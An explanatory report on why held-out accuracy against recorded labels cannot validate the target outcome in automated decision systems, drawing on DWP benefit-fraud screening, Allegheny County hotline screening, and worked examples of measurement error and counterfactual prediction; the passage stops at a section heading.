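# Measurement models and prediction models in automated decision systems, and why held-out accuracy cannot validate the target outcome

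## Background: constructs, recorded labels and held-out testing

An automated decision system is software that uses predictions to make decisions about individuals, or to help people make them. American courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, health-care providers use them to pick patients for extra support, and welfare agencies use them to decide which claims to examine more closely. These organisations' records usually don't contain what they want to know. For example, hospital databases have no column for health need. Developers therefore train a model to predict something that is recorded, such as the cost of a patient's care.

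Building such a system involves choosing a stand-in for the thing of interest and then predicting that stand-in. Engineers have good, routine methods for checking the predictions. They keep some past cases out of training, then measure how well the model predicts them. This doesn't test whether the stand-in was a good choice. For example, if medical bills are used as a stand-in for the need for care, a model could predict the bills exactly and still send help to the wrong patients, if people who need care often go without it.

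### Screening benefit claims for fraud

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The first payment can take up to six weeks to arrive, so new claimants may ask for an advance, a loan that DWP recovers from later payments. By the end of December 2019, DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases of fraud involving advances. A machine-learning model has helped to screen requests for advances since May 2022, according to *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which pieced together the system's history from 51 freedom of information requests.

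DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, describes a model that scores requests for advances before any money is paid. A high score sends the request to an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines it. The employee sees no score and does not know that a model chose the case. Employees also review some low-scoring requests picked at random, which lets the department look for fraud that the model misses. The department paid out 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion.

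The target outcome here is intentional fraud, which depends on what a claimant knew and meant. Accounts differ on what DWP used as its label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes the label as whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which groups honest mistakes with deliberate deception. DWP's data protection assessment states that the model had learned from older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be advances fraud or not. DWP's public record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, mentions only "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the details. The assessment's account is probably the more accurate one for early versions of the model, since it comes from the department that built it. Later versions may have used a different label.

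None of these labels measures intent directly. The inaccuracy label would include a claimant who misread a form. An investigator can miss a skilful fraudster or mistake a confused person for a dishonest one. To evaluate the model, DWP used another proxy, counting a referral as correct if the employee then refused the payment. Elsewhere the same assessment describes these refusals as requests that a human decision maker "confirmed to be fraudulent". Under that definition, a refusal because the claimant could not produce a document would count as fraud.

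By this measure, the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random comparison sample at finding fraudulent requests. Its errors were also uneven across groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their request referred to an employee, but only 0.58 times as likely to be refused after referral. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and were then refused at about the same rate. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and said it would retrain the model. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had already found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

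The gap for older claimants is good evidence that the model over-flags them relative to the claims employees later refuse. Whether it also over-flags them relative to actual fraud depends on whether employees hold a 60-year-old and a 40-year-old to the same standard, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

An older DWP tool picks out housing benefit claims for review, and its inaccuracy label is not in dispute. It uses no machine learning, but it weighs personal characteristics such as age, gender and number of children to estimate the risk that a claim is wrong. In the pilot, 64% of the claims it marked as high risk were wrong. In use, the figure was 37%, then 34%, then 37% over three years, and more than 200,000 people had their claims investigated unnecessarily, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The fall from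 64% is a failure to predict the recorded outcome, and checking new cases was enough to reveal it. Such checks cannot show how many of the wrong claims were fraudulent, because the label covers both fraud and error.

That would matter less if DWP only wanted to correct its payments, because an inaccuracy would then be very nearly the target. The same label can be a good proxy for one purpose and a poor one for another, and DWP's purposes are still changing. In October 2026 it told MPs that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and that its Targeted Case Reviews check claims "at risk of being incorrect" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). By November it was testing a model to choose claims for those reviews, with staff making the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

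### Features, labels and held-out data

The advances model was built with supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the answers somebody recorded for past cases. The recorded answer is the label, such as 1 for a claim with an inaccuracy and 0 for a claim without one. The features are the other information the system has about the case at the time of the decision, such as the claimant's age or number of children.

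A flexible model can memorise the cases in its training data, so builders hold out some cases for testing. Out of 10,000 past claims, they might train on 8,000 and test on the other 2,000. Suppose that 100 of those 2,000 carry the label 1.

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of held-out cases in which the model's yes or no matches the label, so 1,900 matches in 2,000 cases make 95%. If only 5% of the cases have label 1, a model that flagged nobody would also get 95%. The AUC ("area under the curve") avoids this problem by measuring only how well the scores rank cases. It is the chance that a random case with label 1 has a higher score than a random case with label 0. If two claims with label 1 score 0.9 and 0.4, and two with label 0 score 0.6 and 0.1, the claim with label 1 scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.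 A model is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 20 of every 100 claims with a score of 0.2 have label 1.

This report uses "held-out accuracy" to mean how well a model predicts the recorded labels of cases kept out of its training, whichever of these numbers is used to measure it. All of them are calculated only from the scores and the labels. Suppose 30 of the 100 inaccurate claims were frauds and 70 were slips. If 70 were frauds and 30 were slips instead, the accuracy, AUC and calibration would not change, because the calculations don't include intent.

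### Constructs, proxies and two ways for a measure to fail

A construct is a concept that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Health need, teacher effectiveness and socioeconomic status are constructs. Some target outcomes are not constructs, because they can be observed directly, but they may still go unrecorded. For example, a burglary may never reach a police record. In both cases, the system's builders use a proxy, which is a recorded variable that stands in for the target.

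Measures can fail by being unreliable or by being invalid. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions; construct validity is the degree to which it captures the construct it is meant to capture. The two come apart easily, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, retell a case from inside Universal Credit that Human Rights Watch had reported. To work out a claimant's monthly income, the system added up the wages that arrived in a one-month window, and the window opened when the person claimed. A worker whose £1,000 salary came in on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments land in one window. The system would then take £2,000 for the monthly wage and work out the benefit from that. Run the sum a hundred times and it comes to £2,000 every time. It is as reliable as a measure can be,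 and wrong by a factor of two. (Even the correct figure would be only a proxy if the thing of interest were the person's socioeconomic status.)

Averaging repeated measurements reduces some errors but not others. If someone's height is measured many times with an ordinary ruler, the average approaches the true value because errors in opposite directions cancel. This doesn't work for the heights people report on dating websites. Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that both men and women exaggerate their height, but that men do so more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles removes neither the exaggeration nor the difference between the sexes. Labels in a fraud database could have the same problem. Two investigators who read the same 100 files might agree on 95 of them, which is decent reliability, but they might agree because both treat missing paperwork as a sign of guilt.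 If people in one group tend to have less paperwork, the error mostly affects them.

### How the two steps came apart

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology. Coston credits it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl on tests for traits, such as anxiety, for which there is no agreed standard to check a test against. Psychologists therefore have to rely on theory. They state how anxiety should relate to other things people can observe, then check whether test scores show those relationships. The work is slow and never quite finished, because a surprising result may mean that the test is bad or that the theory is wrong.

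Jacobs and Wallach applied this thinking to computing. They argue that many of the harms that fairness researchers discuss are mismatches between a construct and the procedure chosen to measure it, and that computer scientists overlook these mismatches because they use one word for both. For example, the documentation for COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Using "recidivism" to mean "arrest" makes it hard even to ask how far the two differ. Jacobs and Wallach rely on well-known cases and don't count harms, so their evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

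A philosophical critique from 2022 attributes the field's neglect of measurement validation to "predictive reframing", in which developers restate a measurement problem as a prediction problem. Its main case is poverty mapping. In parts of Africa, household surveys can be more than ten years apart, so researchers have tried to fill the gaps with satellite images and phone data. In a well-known 2015 paper on Rwanda, Blumenstock and colleagues trained models on call records from the country's dominant phone network. Their label was a wealth index from a phone survey with eight questions on topics such as owning a refrigerator, a radio or a bicycle, having electricity, and the number of children. They used a standard statistical procedure to combine the answers into one number. These details appear only in the supplementary material. Strictly speaking, the model predicts the index value that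 a person's answers to the phone survey would produce. The critique objects that the researchers did not validate the index as a measure of poverty, and that the usual tests of the model gave them no reason to.

The critique includes two objections to having economists validate the index and engineers predict it as separate tasks. First, developers seldom tell policymakers that half the work is still to do, and present the output as "poverty". Second, a model's output can correlate well with the index, and the index with poverty, without the output correlating with poverty. If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between the output and poverty could be anything from −0.02 to 1, since the part of the index that the model predicts may be unrelated to poverty. The proposed remedy is to treat the trained model as a measuring instrument in its own right, which its makers calibrated against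 the survey index as one might calibrate a cheap thermometer against a good one. They would then need to provide evidence that it measures poverty.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the prediction problem and adds a separate measurement model with its own assumptions. Y* is the target outcome and Y is the proxy. The measurement model links the two, and a prediction model estimates Y from the features, X. In the benefit example, Y* is intentional fraud, Y might be an investigator's finding, and X is the information in the claim. Z is what the human decision maker finds out but the model never gets, such as how a claimant explains a discrepancy over the phone. The paper also includes decisions, because they can change the outcome or determine whether anyone records it.

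Both proposals require evidence about Y*, and they differ mainly in whether that evidence concerns the finished instrument or the link between proxy and target. Separating the measurement model from the prediction model has the practical advantage of putting the assumptions about the label in writing, where others can object to them. The correlation example shows why this separation is not enough, since a proxy that is good on average can still mislead if a model learns to predict the wrong part of it.

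Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a model, and found that only a small fraction had examined any aspect of the difference between Y and Y*.

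## The measurement model: how recorded data become a stand-in for the target

Guerdan and colleagues write the measurement model as an equation:

Ŷ* = Fₘ(X, Zᵣ, D, Y)

Ŷ* is the measurement hypothesis, the value a system's builders treat as if it were the target outcome. Fₘ is the rule that produces it, and the brackets hold the four kinds of information the rule may use.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, child abuse hotline workers receive about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones a social worker should investigate. A model helps them by estimating, from county records, the chance that the child will end up in foster care. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that the workers are instead trying to judge whether the child is at risk. That is the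 target outcome, Y*, which no database records.

X is what the system knows when the call comes in, such as the family's earlier contacts with the courts, welfare and mental health services. Zᵣ is information that the builders have during development but that the finished system cannot use. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give the example of the call's content, which hotlines recorded but their software could not analyse while the worker was deciding. Zᵣ can also include data that the builders hold but that law or ethics bars the model from using, such as a family's race. D is the past decision, here whether a worker sent someone to investigate. Y is one proxy or several, such as whether the child went into foster care within 730 days of the call.

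Builders can't train Fₘ the way they train a prediction model, because Y* is missing from every past case. For example, a child might have stayed at home after an investigation, in a family that accepted help from the county. One rule would label this child 0 because there was no foster placement, while another would label the child 1 because an investigator thought the family needed help. Nothing in the records favours either rule, so the builders need an argument about what "at risk" means and how county staff produce the records.

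### Using a label as it stands

The simplest rule copies a single proxy, so that Ŷ* = Y, and it is right only if Y* = Y. Builders who train on the foster-care column as their label adopt this rule, even if they never discuss it. They assume that every child at risk goes into foster care and that no other child does. The first assumption is hard to believe, since the county can often reduce the risk with services that keep the family together. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that if call workers came to follow such scores, they might mainly investigate families that they would then separate, and miss children whom earlier help would have protected.

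Some research methods rely on the same assumption, including those that pass a case from a model to a person when the person is likely to do better. They identify such cases by comparing the person's and the model's judgments with the recorded label. A call worker who correctly spots a child at risk therefore counts as wrong if the child stays at home with support. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried one of these methods on the county's data. It predicted foster care about as well as their own method, which combines outcomes with experts' decisions, but it was significantly worse at finding the families to whom investigators offered services.

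Most of the experiments that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed also make this assumption. The researchers extended an existing survey to 2022 and kept the 72 experiments in which a model made predictions to support a decision. Of these, 66 (about 92%) treated the label as the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and ruled out any effect of the decision on the outcome. In one of the 66, people counted jellybeans with advice from an algorithm. The assumption is harmless there because the count has a right answer that a guess can't change.

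An experiment with jellybeans can show that people ignore good advice, but its results are hard to apply to a place like the hotline. A call worker who overrides a foster-care score may be ignoring good advice, or may have noticed a danger that foster-care records don't capture. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment designed to distinguish these two cases. Of the six remaining experiments, only one, on toxic online comments, examined error in the label itself. Two examined facts about houses that people could see but that were missing from the model's inputs, two examined things judges care about besides risk, and one examined biased selection in hiring. None varied the effect of the decision on the outcome.

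### How the gap between proxy and target arises

Guerdan and colleagues look for where a label can go wrong by drawing the process that produced it as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In the diagram, the human decision depends on X and on Z, the information that only people find out, while an algorithm's advice depends only on X. The arrow from the target to its proxy represents the measurement model.

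In some tasks, an arrow also runs from the decision to the target and the proxy. Estimating the nutrients in a meal doesn't change the meal, but a college's decision to tutor a student may change whether the student passes. Guerdan and colleagues call the first kind of outcome decision-independent and the second decision-dependent. Measurement error can occur with both kinds, but the other four sources of bias they describe (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) require the arrow from the decision to the outcome.

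Measurement error is a systematic difference between the target and what somebody recorded in its place. How much harm it does depends a good deal on whose records are wrong. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a test for whether the error differs between groups, which depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of the target. If the proxy is an effect, as a diagnosis is of a disease, the test is whether people who have the disease are equally likely to be diagnosed in every group. If the proxy is a cause, as high blood pressure is of stroke, the test is whether people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke in every group.

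Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors diagnose 90 in one group and 60 in the other. A model that predicted diagnoses perfectly would miss four times as many sick people in the second group, but comparing its predictions with the diagnoses would show no errors. Training a separate model for each group, a common way to improve predictions for both, could make things worse here because each model would learn its own group's rate of diagnosis more exactly. Mhasawade and colleagues add that a proxy can pass their test and still be a poor guide to fairness, because if it is noisy enough, it may not show a real difference between the groups.

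Intervention effects arise when the decision changes the outcome. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a class in which tutoring guarantees a pass, but only boys can attend because the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice. The teachers have a model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. Some of the boys it flags get tutoring and pass, so comparing the predictions with the exam results counts these boys as false alarms. The model looks unfair to boys, although it correctly predicted what the teachers wanted to know.

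The target outcome depends on the decision being made. An agency offering help wants to find the people who would do badly without it, and a lender wants to know who would default if it made the loan. Each target is an outcome under one particular decision, but the records contain outcomes that followed a mixture of decisions. Introducing a new system also changes that mixture. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should treat introducing a predictive model as a change of policy, since it alters decisions and through them outcomes. A label that was an adequate stand-in for the target under the old policy may therefore mean something different in data collected under the new one.

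Labels are selective when one of the possible decisions leaves no outcome to record. A court can see whether a defendant gets into trouble before trial only if a judge released that defendant. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

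Missing outcomes are a bigger problem than they would be if judges released people at random. Because the features of a case influenced the past decision, the recorded outcomes have selection bias. If judges have detained most defendants with long records, the data contain few outcomes for such people, and a model will tend to be less reliable for the groups that judges usually detained.

Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose judges tend to release defendants who have a relative in court to vouch for them, and these defendants are less likely to reoffend. If nobody records whether a relative came, the released defendants will reoffend less often than detained defendants with the same file would have if released. Standard corrections can't fully remove this difference, because they only compare people whose files match.

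Information that people have but a model lacks can be useful in a decision-independent task. For example, someone who has seen a house may correct a model's estimate of its price. In a decision-dependent task, such information influenced the past decisions that shaped the data, so it can also bias the model's training.

### Actual care and hypothetical care

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a well-known medical case in which every label was correct but the model was still dangerous. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, was working on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another program, trained on the same data, produced human-readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's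 risk of death. Doctors explained that this was probably because they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate. A hospital that allocated beds by predicted risk would therefore have given these patients low priority.

The death counts were accurate, so Tal concludes that the fault lay in what the deaths were supposed to represent. A patient's outcome depends on both their condition and their care, and doctors treat sicker and more vulnerable patients differently. A doctor choosing care wants to separate the effects of condition and care, and so needs to know how patients would fare if they all received the same treatment. The records can't contain that outcome, because doctors never treated everyone the same.

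Tal calls the resulting error target specification bias and distinguishes it from two more familiar problems: data acquisition error, as when a clerk enters a positive test as negative, and label bias, as when a test misses a disease. More accurate data entry and testing would remove both problems but not target specification bias. This bias can also arise when the label and the target are the same kind of thing, unlike cost and illness. Here, both are deaths from pneumonia. More data from the same hospital would not expose the error, because doctors there would still send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

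Tal argues that engineers confuse the label with the variable it stands in for if they say supervised learning is only meant to find patterns in what actually happened, and call a model accurate when it does so. Tal looks to metrology, the science of measurement, for a better idea of accuracy. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the definition. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate how the clock would run at zero density. They add the uncertainty of that estimate to the clock's stated error. When they calibrate a less accurate clock against an atomic one, they include the atomic clock's errors and do not treat a perfect match as perfect accuracy. Tal would like developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way.

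The pneumonia case supports the argument well, but "the same care" needs to be defined. Asthmatic patients might look fairly safe if every patient went to intensive care, but very unsafe if every patient went home. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone mostly needs to know the risk if that person goes home. Tal accepts that several hypothetical outcomes can be compared, and that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about which one matters. *Prediction meets causal inference* describes one common choice, the risk if nobody received the treatment, and gives the example of a couple's chance of pregnancy without IVF.

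The argument also has less force where nobody is choosing a treatment. A manager estimating how many beds the hospital will need next month needs to know what will happen under the care that doctors actually give. For models that do inform treatment, the need for hypothetical predictions is widely recognised. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the usual ways of building clinical models don't justify reading their predictions as the effects of an action, and surveys methods that do.

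### Estimating the outcome under a given decision

One such method replaces the recorded outcome with an estimate of what would have happened under a chosen decision. Coston, Mishler and colleagues applied it to the hotline. They chose "no investigation" as the decision and used another call about the same child within six months as the proxy. Foster care would not have worked because it is recorded only for cases under investigation.

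Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose a county took 200 calls, half of them about families it already knew.

| Family | Investigated | Called about again | Not investigated | Called about again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the county | 80 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Not known | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |

A model trained on the recorded outcomes would estimate an 18% risk for known families, because 18 of the 100 had another call. That figure includes the effect of the investigations that most of them received. Of the 20 known families that nobody investigated, 10 had another call, so the estimated risk without an investigation is 50%. For families not known to the county, the estimates are 9% from the recorded outcomes and 10% without an investigation. Using the recorded outcomes would therefore leave out most of the risk that known families face without an investigation, and these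 are the families whom investigations seemed to help.

The general rule is that the expected outcome without an investigation, for cases with features X, equals the average recorded outcome among uninvestigated cases with the same X. In symbols, with Y⁰ for the outcome without an investigation and D = 0 for the decision not to investigate:

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

Three assumptions make this valid. Consistency means that an uninvestigated case's recorded outcome is its outcome without an investigation, and that investigating one family does not affect another's outcome. Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same X, the workers' choice whether to investigate was unrelated to how the case would have turned out without an investigation. Positivity means that every kind of case had some chance of going uninvestigated.

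Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend, and data on past cases cannot test it. The workers in the example may have left 20 known families alone because those calls sounded less worrying. If so, 50% is too low for the other 80. Information that exists only during development, Zᵣ in the measurement equation, can help. Suppose the county kept recordings, and 60 of the 100 calls about known families turn out to have been alarming. Workers investigated 55 of those and 25 of the 40 calmer ones. Among the calls they did not investigate, four of the five alarming ones (80%) and six of the 15 calmer ones (40%) led to another call. Averaging these rates over all 100 calls gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

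The finished system will not have the content of the call. Its only input will be that the county knows the family, and the correct prediction from that is 64%. Builders often drop information that the system will not have, which here would have given them 50%. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova describe the two-stage correction used above, which estimates the outcome with all the information and then averages over the part that the system will lack. They prefer a version that also models how workers made their decisions, because it can do well when the decisions are easier to model than the outcomes. Neither version can make up for a lack of data. The 80% above comes from five calls, and if workers had investigated every alarming call, there would be no data from which to estimate it.

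Coston, Mishler and colleagues first tried their approach on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. Without help, 40% of cases would have gone badly, but help was so effective that only 17% of the recorded outcomes were bad. When tested against those recorded outcomes, the ordinary model scored better than the model that estimated Y⁰, even though the latter was better at predicting the outcome without help.

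The researchers then used more than 30,000 real calls from Allegheny County. The ordinary model again scored better on the ordinary test, and the other model scored better on a test that estimated, for every call, the outcome without an investigation. The true outcomes were unknown this time, so the researchers also checked both models against later foster placements, which neither had learned to predict. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the other had 0.62. If workers had investigated the half of calls that the ordinary model scored highest, they would have missed nearly half of the children later placed in foster care, whereas with the other model they would have identified 73% of them.

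An AUC of 0.62 is modest, but the difference between the models is large and in the direction the theory predicts. Exchangeability is also more plausible here than in many settings, because the data included the call workers' own ratings of risk and danger. However, the method does not correct measurement error. A second call depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, and a child in an isolated family can be in danger without anyone calling.

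### Combining proxies and borrowing experts' judgement

If no single proxy is good enough, builders can combine several. An experiment on university admissions, one of the 72 in the review, measured a student's success as an average of grades, the respect of fellow students and the prestige of the student's first employer. Builders who use an average assume that each part belongs in the concept and that the weights are right. Suppose one student scores 90, 50 and 40 out of 100, and another scores 60 on all three. With equal weights they tie at 60. If grades count double, the first student moves ahead with 67.5, and nobody could determine from admissions records which weights are correct.

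Another approach treats the proxies as noisy signs of a hidden yes-or-no condition and estimates each proxy's error rate from the pattern of agreement among them. It usually assumes that the proxies' errors are independent given the true condition. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) applies this approach to three or more labels for the same item, from people or language models.

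De-Arteaga and colleagues use past decisions as part of the label, reasoning that experienced workers are reliable on some kinds of case and guess on others. The label is the workers' decision where they agree and the recorded outcome elsewhere. Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers have to infer agreement. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions and pick out the calls where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. A probability that high might reflect the habits of one worker who handles all the calls of a certain type, such as those on the night shift. The researchers therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if a given worker's cases counted for slightly more, and drop the cases in which one or a few workers have most of the influence.

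The workers' agreement can also help with selective labels. If workers never investigate a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes for it and methods that rely on positivity don't work, but the workers' agreement still provides a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined label will be closer to the target on average if, in the cases where experts agree, their decision matches the target more often than the recorded outcome does. Nobody can check this condition from the records, since experts may agree because they share a mistake.

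Their simulations used the vital signs of real emergency patients and 20 invented experts who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, while the target also included patients in severe pain and patients over 65. A model trained on admissions alone had an AUC of about 0.80 against the target, and a label combining admissions with the experts' decisions raised it to 0.86. The combined label kept a smaller advantage when half of the experts turned away every woman (0.82) and when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority (0.81). When every expert turned away every woman, the method treated their shared prejudice as knowledge, and the AUC fell to 0.60, far below that of the model trained on admissions alone.

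In that last simulation, the gap between men's and women's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points compared with the model trained on admissions. In the milder cases, it shifted by 10 to 21 points. A large shift is a warning sign that calls for a closer look, although it could also mean that the old label was the unfair one.

On 46,544 real calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk model, the combined label worked roughly as hoped. The resulting model was considerably better than the foster-care model at finding families who were offered services or whose investigators confirmed the allegation, and about as good at predicting foster care. This is decent evidence that call workers respond to something foster care leaves out, but weaker evidence that they are responding to real risk. Social workers in the same child welfare system decided which allegations to confirm and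 whom to offer services, so a belief they share with the call workers would make the results look better than they are.

The researchers also checked for racial bias. Among the quarter of calls with the highest scores, 50.0% involved at least one Black child under the combined label and 48.8% under the foster-care label, compared with 40.5% of all calls. They take this as a preliminary sign that the new label does not add racial bias. The comparison does not show whether either model flags Black families too often, because that depends on how many of the children were really at risk.

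## The prediction model and what held-out testing can show

Once builders have a measurement hypothesis, Ŷ*, they train a second model to predict it for new cases. Guerdan and colleagues write this step as:

Ŷ = Fₚ(X, D)

The prediction model, Fₚ, produces the prediction, Ŷ. It has fewer inputs than the measurement model because it has to work before anyone knows the outcome (Y) and without the information that builders have only during development (Zᵣ). The human decision (D) is an input only if a person decides first and the system then uses that decision. Most prediction models leave it out.

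Ŷ* is available for every past case, so an algorithm can learn the prediction model Fₚ from the records, and builders can test it on held-out cases. This test only counts mismatches between Ŷ and Ŷ*, so Guerdan and colleagues warn that a strong result is not enough to claim valid predictions of the target outcome Y*.

### What a held-out test estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a held-out test as a measuring instrument and ask what it measures. Its reading is the empirical error, the model's average penalty over n held-out cases:

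R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for case i, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. With yes-or-no answers, the penalty is usually 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, so the empirical error is the share of mismatches. Builders use the empirical error to estimate the expected error, the average penalty over the population the cases came from.

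The estimate is sound if the test cases played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one unchanging population, and are numerous enough. If a model's predictions differ from the labels in 200 of 2,000 test cases, for example, its empirical error is 10%, and a 95% confidence interval for its expected error runs from about 8.7% to 11.3%.

This result is useful for comparing models on the same task, but yᵢ in the formula is whatever the builders put in the label column. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any larger conclusion needs extra assumptions, which people should state and support separately. If the labels above are investigators' findings of fraud, the test shows that the model disagrees with investigators on about 10% of claims. That means the model is wrong about fraud on about 10% of claims only if the investigators are right.

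### How little the test data rule out

A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Here, the data and assumptions identify the model's expected error against the label but not its true error, which is the share of cases in which the model is wrong about the target.

The test data contain features and labels but not the target outcome, Y*. For any yes-or-no model f, they are therefore compatible with any true error from 0 to 1. If Y* = f(X) in every case, the true error is 0. If Y* = 1 − f(X) in a random quarter of cases and Y* = f(X) in the rest, it is 0.25. If Y* = 1 − f(X) in every case, it is 1. The features and labels are the same in all three situations, so any number calculated from them is also the same.

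A model that matches 90% of investigators' findings could be wrong about fraud every time only if the investigators were wrong about 90% of the time. Few people would believe that. They have good reason to reject it, but that reason comes from what they know about investigators, not from the held-out test. If someone can use that knowledge to estimate how often investigators are wrong, the estimate can also narrow the range of how accurate the model could be about fraud.

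Let e be the share of cases in which the model disagrees with the proxy, and d the share in which the proxy disagrees with the target. With yes-or-no outcomes, two disagreements cancel out: if the label is wrong and the model disagrees with the label, the model is right. If m is the share of cases in which both disagreements occur, then:

true error = e + d − 2m

The overlap, m, can't be larger than the smaller of e and d. It also can't be negative, or less than e + d − 1. Putting in these limits gives:

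|e − d| ≤ true error ≤ min(e + d, 2 − e − d)

Suppose that e = 0.10 and d = 0.20. In 1,000 cases, the model disagrees with 100 labels, and 200 labels are wrong.

| Wrong labels that the model disagrees with | Model's errors about the target | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 20 | 260 | 26% |
| 0 | 300 | 30% |

The middle row shows the case where the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated. The test estimates e and gives no information about d or m. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on the true error for cases where the model's and the labeller's mistakes may be related.

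Under the formula, making a model match the labels more closely can increase its true error. A model that matches every label (e = 0) has a true error of exactly d, because it reproduces every mistake in the proxy. In the first row of the table, the model misses 10% of the labels and is wrong about the target 10% of the time. Improving it until it matched every label would double its true error to 20%.

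The size of m depends mostly on whether the proxy's errors follow a pattern. A model can't learn a clerk's random typing slips, so it will often be right where the clerk is wrong. If investigators treat missing paperwork as a sign of guilt, the model can learn to do the same, and it will then agree with them when they are wrong. When the proxy's errors are systematic, training on the proxy therefore tends to push the true error towards the upper end of the range.

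Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed data on BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. Compared with a laboratory PCR test, it appeared to miss 8.3% of infections in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. Obradović assumed, from other research, that the PCR test never gave a false positive but caught only 90% of infections. Of every 100 infected people, the PCR test would find 90, and the rapid test would miss about 14 of those. The rapid test would also miss at least six of the ten people the PCR test had missed, because few people in the study tested positive on the rapid test but negative on the PCR test. Under these assumptions, the true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%, higher than both published figures.

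The range is narrow because of outside evidence about the PCR test. Without the 90% figure, the study's own data could not have shown that the published rates were too low, however many patients it had enrolled.

### The same recorded rate with different amounts of fraud

It helps to divide the proxy's errors into two kinds. Let a be the share of true negatives that the proxy records as positive, and b the share of true positives that it records as negative. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use an equation that links the recorded rate, r, to the true rate, p:

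r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

The first part is the true positives that the proxy catches, and the second is the true negatives that it wrongly marks. Solving for p gives:

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose reviewers find 30% of a certain class of benefit claims to be inaccurate, and the department uses inaccuracy as its proxy for fraud.

| a: share of honest claims marked inaccurate | b: share of frauds that reviewers miss | Recorded inaccuracy | True fraud |
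|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30% | 12.5% |

In the second row, 500 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent and reviewers catch 300 of them. In the third, only 125 are fraudulent. Reviewers catch them all, but they also find honest mistakes in 175 of the other 875 claims. The test set looks the same in all three rows. A model that scored every claim 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated against the label in each row. But the department would presumably treat the claimants differently if it knew that half of them were committing fraud than if it knew that one in eight were.

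### When the ranking of cases survives

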